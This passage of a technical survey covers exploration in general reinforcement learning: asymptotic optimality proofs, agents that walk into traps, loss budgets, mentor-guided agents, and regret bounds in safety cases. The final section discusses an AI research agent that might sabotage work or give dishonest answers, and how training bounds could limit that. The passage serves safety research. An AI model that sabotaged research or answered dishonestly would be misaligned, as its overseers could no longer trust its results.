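Later agents extend these results to environments with random outcomes. Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp acts like AIXI most of the time, but explores for an effective horizon whenever it expects exploration to move its posterior by more than a slowly falling threshold. Its prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and exploration becomes rarer. Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, provided the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

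Leike, Lattimore and colleagues adapt Thompson sampling instead in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). Their agent draws an environment and acts as if it were the true one for a full effective horizon before drawing again, because some discoveries need a sequence of actions, like the three downs. The expected gap between the agent's value and the best value tends to zero in every environment in the class.

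This is weaker than strong asymptotic optimality. In one of their examples, a path to a higher reward might open at any step but never does. The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis in which the path has just opened, and starts down it. These attempts become rarer but never stop, and with γ = 0.9, each produces a value gap of at least 0.045. Cohen and colleagues list the agent as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues leave this open. Neither weak asymptotic optimality nor convergence of the expected gap implies the other.

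Leike and colleagues also show that their version of Thompson sampling has sublinear regret, as good bandit algorithms do, if the environment is recoverable and the discount function is suitable. An environment is recoverable if an agent that follows any policy, however bad, for t steps and then switches to the best one has almost the same expected value from then on as an agent that followed the best policy throughout. The difference must tend to zero as t grows.

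Recoverability rules out permanent traps. With geometric discounting, it also rules out environments where the agent can recover from mistakes but needs several steps to do so. Suppose it takes ten steps without reward to get back from a bad state. With γ = 0.9, those steps account for 65% of the agent's remaining discount weight, whether the mistake happens at step 100 or step 1,000,000. Because this loss never shrinks, the environment is not recoverable. If the effective horizon grows over time, the loss from ten steps eventually becomes negligible.

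Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieve the strong standard with an agent called Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner). Inq considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to follow those it expects to be more informative. At each step, its probability of taking the next action of a given m-step expedition is the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and a constant times the expected information gain. For a three-step expedition, that probability is at most 1 in 36 at each step, so this rule leads Inq to complete the expedition at most about once in 47,000 attempts.

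The 2011 impossibility result doesn't apply to Inq because Inq chooses actions at random. The proof needs a step T after which the policy never makes a long enough test, and no such step is guaranteed for Inq. If the true environment is ν, no observation before Inq plays down three times in a row can rule ν out, so the weight of ν stays above some positive level. Playing three downs therefore remains informative, and the probability of exploring can't tend to zero until Inq has found out whether ν is the true environment. Once little is left to learn, the probability of exploring tends to zero and the value of Inq's policy converges to the optimum.

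The proof also needs a bounded horizon, meaning that the agent does not become ever more far-sighted. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition. Inq's predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead, but a growing horizon might extend past the steps it predicts accurately. Cohen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that strong optimality is impossible when the horizon grows without bound. Inq is not computable, and they note that no computable policy, even a randomized one, can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

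They also tested approximations of the agents in simulated grids with a single source of reward, averaging over 50 runs. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, which tended to move at random when it drew a hypothesis that placed the reward beyond its six-step planning range.

### What happens when there are traps

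Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current position. Suppose an agent walks into a trap where every later reward is 0. Its value and the best achievable value are then both 0, so there is no gap between them. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that destroys itself on its first step satisfies strong asymptotic optimality. Regret, by contrast, would count all the reward the agent lost by entering the trap.

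The definition therefore gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, and Cohen and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that satisfying it also leads agents into them. Their theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions in the true environment brings the agent's value close to 1 in the long run. Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed k-step plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

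The proof again uses an environment with a hidden reward. Suppose a situation recurs forever, but the agent carries out a certain plan from it only seven times. Another computable environment matches the true one until the eighth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's data never rule out this other environment. There, the agent keeps passing up a value of 1 while its own value stays clearly below 1, by the No Heaven assumption, so it is not strongly optimal. A strongly optimal agent must therefore try every such plan infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

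Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". They call the agent incapacitated if that event becomes inaccessible, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have some means of destroying itself. But they accept that this doesn't hold for a chess program. The designer of a system with a narrow task might be glad to make destruction inaccessible. A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents, for which an event must happen or stop being regularly accessible.

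The theorem gives no timescale, and the time can vary widely, as Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent shows. Its first action is always random, so if it has two actions and one leads into a trap, it has a 50% chance of entering the trap on its first step. If the trap instead requires a particular sequence of ten actions, random bursts alone would need on the order of 10²³ steps to produce that sequence once, which would take billions of years at a million steps a second.

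A designer can also reject asymptotic optimality as a goal. The theorem applies to agents that must eventually do well in every computable environment, including those where an apparently fatal action leads to a large reward. Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough, and never found out because he never jumped. An agent that refuses such tests gives up the guarantee and may miss a real opportunity. Given what the guarantee requires, they consider AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable, and they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

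In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser, Hutter and colleagues extend AIXI to agents that model themselves as part of the world. They acknowledge that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in general and name added exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as a remedy.

Kim and Lee (2026) introduce AIQI in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. AIQI is an agent that predicts its future rewards directly, without modelling the environment. They prove that its value eventually stays within any chosen distance ε of the optimum, provided its class of predictors includes the correct one for its own behaviour. They also add random exploration to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions, to repair a gap in an earlier proof of its optimality.

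AIQI explores at a constant rate forever. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, Kim and Lee's theorem limits that rate to one random action per thousand steps. If AIQI had two actions and one was always fatal, exploring at the maximum rate would kill it after 2,000 steps on average.

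## Exploration where mistakes are costly: budgets, mentors and safety cases

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues criticised standard exploration methods for making no attempt to avoid danger. A learner that explores at random will sometimes do harm, and an optimistic learner favours actions it has little data on. When mistakes are serious or permanent, a designer can limit how much the learner loses while exploring, let a trusted mentor do the exploring, or use the learner only where no single mistake matters much.

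### Budgets for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, set a cap on losses. Lattimore and Szepesvári are the other two authors. Their example is a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The current website is a default arm with a known mean reward μ₀, and there are K alternatives with unknown means between 0 and 1. With high probability, the learner must satisfy

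μ(A₁) + μ(A₂) + … + μ(Aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t

in every round t, where μ(Aₛ) is the mean of the arm it plays in round s and α is the fraction it may lose. The budget is the left side minus the right.

If μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the learner has to average a reward of at least 0.45 per round. A default pull adds 0.05 to the budget and a pull of an arm with mean 0.4 subtracts 0.05, so one default pull offsets one pull of that arm. Offsetting one pull of an arm with mean 0 takes nine default pulls.

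The learner doesn't know which alternatives are bad, so the paper's algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses a pessimistic estimate of the budget. In each round it finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, then calculates a lower confidence bound on the budget that would remain after playing it. It plays the arm if this lower bound is at least zero, and otherwise plays the default.

An untested arm might have a mean of 0, so in the example the learner plays the default for nine rounds and tries its first alternative in the tenth. It treats each alternative's mean as 0 until the data rule this out. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, ruling it out takes about 110 pulls for an arm with mean 0.4. Early on, the learner therefore explores in only about one round in ten, although its true budget would allow more.

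A simpler method is to save first, playing the default until the budget covers the worst-case regret of ordinary UCB. This multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example. The regret of Conservative UCB is of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a logarithmic term. UCB without the constraint would have regret of the same order as the first term, so the constraint only adds the second. With four alternatives, and leaving out constants, the two terms are about 850 and 1,450 at 10,000 rounds, and 9,700 and 1,900 at a million. Over a long enough horizon, the price of the constraint is small compared with the ordinary cost of learning.

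No algorithm can avoid this extra regret altogether. Wu and colleagues prove that if a learner meets the constraint whatever the alternatives' means are, then for some means its regret is at least the larger of √(Kn)/7.2 and K/(51αμ₀), provided μ₀ is not too close to 0 or 1. In the example these are 28 and 1.6 at 10,000 rounds, so the constraint raises the lower bound only when α is below about 0.6%. The proof uses the constraint only in the final round, so letting the learner break it early and make up the shortfall later would not improve the worst-case rate.

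Wu and colleagues simulated a default arm with mean 0.5, one arm with mean 0.6 and three with mean 0.4, averaging over about 4,000 runs. Conservative UCB had more regret than UCB when α was small, but with α = 0.1 it did nearly as well in the long run. Having to learn μ₀ made little difference. Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm of Lattimore's, had very low regret but broke the constraint in early rounds.

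Budgets are harder to manage when actions change the learner's state. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the default policy may then fail to rebuild the budget, because exploration can leave the learner in a state where even the default earns little. The benchmark is still what the default would have earned if it had run from the start. Their algorithm, CUCRL2, pessimistically estimates an exploratory policy's reward before running it, and runs the default if the estimate is too low. In a simulated inventory problem, CUCRL2 always met the constraint. UCRL2, the unconstrained algorithm of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, broke it a significant number of times in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps.

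The guarantee for CUCRL2 assumes that every policy, however bad, eventually gets from any state to any other. This is stronger than assuming a finite diameter, and it rules out traps. A budget could not cover the losses in a trap indefinitely anyway, because the default arm could no longer replenish it. If the learner in the website example saved for 900 rounds, it would have a budget of 45. In a trap that gave no reward, it would lose 0.45 a round and run out after 100 rounds. Any budget in this example would run out in a ninth of the time it took to save.

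Savings also let a learner do very badly for a while, since the same 45 would cover 100 consecutive pulls of an arm with mean 0. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) prevent this by requiring the expected reward of every episode to stay above a threshold. Their example is a robot that should not be damaged while it learns to walk. Their algorithm, StepMix, mixes the default policy with an optimistic one so that even a pessimistic estimate of the reward stays above the threshold. The constraint again adds a term to the regret.

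But this constraint still applies to the average reward. Suppose the default earns 10 per episode and the threshold is 9. A policy that earns 10 in 95% of episodes, but wrecks the robot and earns nothing in the other 5%, has an expected reward of 9.5, so the constraint allows it. In the model, the robot also returns to its starting point for the next episode, whatever happened in the last one.

### Asking a mentor

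A mentor can know that an action is dangerous before the learner has tried it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee in their 2020 paper on how asymptotically optimal agents get destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee usually acts as AIXI would. To explore, it hands control to the mentor and learns from what the mentor does and what happens next. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more, using a rule much like Inq's.

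Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of handing over tends to zero and the value of its policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof assumes a bounded horizon and a prior that includes both the true environment and the mentor's policy. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but the designer has to trust it not to cause the disaster in question.

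Mentee's test environment was a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee averaged more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

However, Mentee's safety extends only to its exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could generalise badly and destroy itself while taking what it believes is the best action. Their guarantee would still hold because, like asymptotic optimality, it concerns only how well the agent does from its current position.

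Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) deals with this in a more limited setting. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there, so if the mentor takes only safe actions, the agent does too. The agent can approach optimal reward even if the mentor usually chooses worse actions, as long as the mentor has some chance of choosing the best one. This may be slow, because a mentor that picks the best action 1% of the time has to act in a state 100 times, on average, before the agent sees that action.

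The method needs a finite set of states that the agent can revisit. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) add that the method assumes a finite number of hypotheses and that its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. They argue that in the real world an agent never sees exactly the same state twice.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), relies instead on similarity between situations. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent never observes this probability. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities across rounds. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own, and this has to tend to zero as the horizon grows.

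An average risk that tends to zero as the number of rounds grows would not be enough. A risk of 1/√n in each of n rounds meets that condition, but with 10,000 rounds the risk is 1% per round, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations: following advice from one situation in another adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between them. Even under this assumption, they prove that if an agent's queries take up a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret tends to 1. In the worst case, the agent is therefore almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

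In the proof, each situation is a random point between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses between two actions. The interval is divided into many short sections, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe there. The other action carries a small risk of catastrophe, which is highest at the section's midpoint. With a million rounds, about 32,000 sections and the constant set to 1, a wrong action causes catastrophe about once in 126,000 times. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times gets no answer for at least 97% of the sections and has to guess there. It guesses wrong nearly half a million times and has about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

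The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm, which limits how often it disagrees with the mentor. Before taking an action, it also compares its situation with the earlier ones in which the mentor recommended that action, and asks for help if none is close enough. Asking for help limits the danger of each disagreement, and the two limits together make the total regret tend to zero.

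The number of queries depends heavily on how many dimensions are needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, it is of order n^(5/6) over n rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is about 100,000 queries in a million rounds. With ten dimensions, it is about 720,000, so the agent asks for help in most rounds.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the method to maximising reward in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and act separately, so an agent that enters a trap the mentor avoids loses reward relative to the mentor in every later round. Regret and the number of queries both grow more slowly than the horizon, which Plaut and colleagues describe as the first such guarantee for this setting. With ten dimensions, the rate still implies about 530,000 queries in a million steps. The agent also needs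 an exact measure of how far its state is from earlier ones, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The mentor may be suboptimal, but the agent learns only from the mentor's choices and never uses rewards, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to do better than the mentor.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent like AIXI pessimistic. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a very large negative reward. Suppose that reward is −100 and the agent's current policy has a value of 0.9. A new plan with a value of 1 if it works and −100 if it fails is worth trying only if its chance of failure is below about 1 in 1,000. If failure had a value of 0 instead, the agent would accept a chance of up to 1 in 10.

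The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random, less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor is of order T^(2/3+ε) after T steps, for any small ε > 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the random handovers alone would put a mentor in charge about 19% of the time around step one million, and 3% around step one billion. Like Mentee's guarantee, this one compares the agent with mentors starting from the agent's current position.

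A separate safety theorem guarantees that the actions the agent chooses for itself never cause an event with a sufficiently simple computable description before a mentor has caused it. The agent therefore avoids simple kinds of disaster that its mentors always avoid. The mentors only need to know a safe action and don't have to recognise every dangerous one. But the theorem doesn't cover disasters that take a long description to specify, and it doesn't rule out the agent repeating a simple disaster that a mentor has already caused.

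### Regret bounds in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A regret bound can support a safety case when individual errors are tolerable. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little. In such situations, developers can keep training the system on its recent behaviour and correct errors before they add up to serious harm.

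*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues, applies this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. Developers train the agent through debate, in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers, and continue training it during deployment. The argument has four parts: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it will not become much less honest during deployment, and the setting tolerates some errors.

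Regret bounds are relevant to the claim about continued honesty. Suppose each dishonest answer counts as a loss of 1 and the training method guarantees regret of at most √n against a policy that is always honest. Over a million answers, the agent then gives at most 1,000 dishonest ones on average, or 0.1%. If each of these spoils one experiment that other researchers will repeat, the company can probably tolerate that.

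The bound doesn't limit which answers are dishonest, so all 1,000 dishonest answers could be to the most important questions. Giving serious errors more weight doesn't solve this. If the worst error counts as a loss of C, the standard regret bound grows by a factor of C, to C√n, which still allows 1,000 of the worst errors. When one such error would be a disaster, the safety case needs a bound on the total chance of catastrophe, like the one Plaut and colleagues prove, or safeguards that make the error recoverable.

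The argument also assumes that training explores enough to find the behaviour it is meant to reward, but language models have not always explored well without help. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 simple bandit problems described in text. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the prompt asked it to reason step by step and included a summary of each arm's past rewards. In most of the failures, the model stopped trying the best arm early and never returned to it. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones explore.
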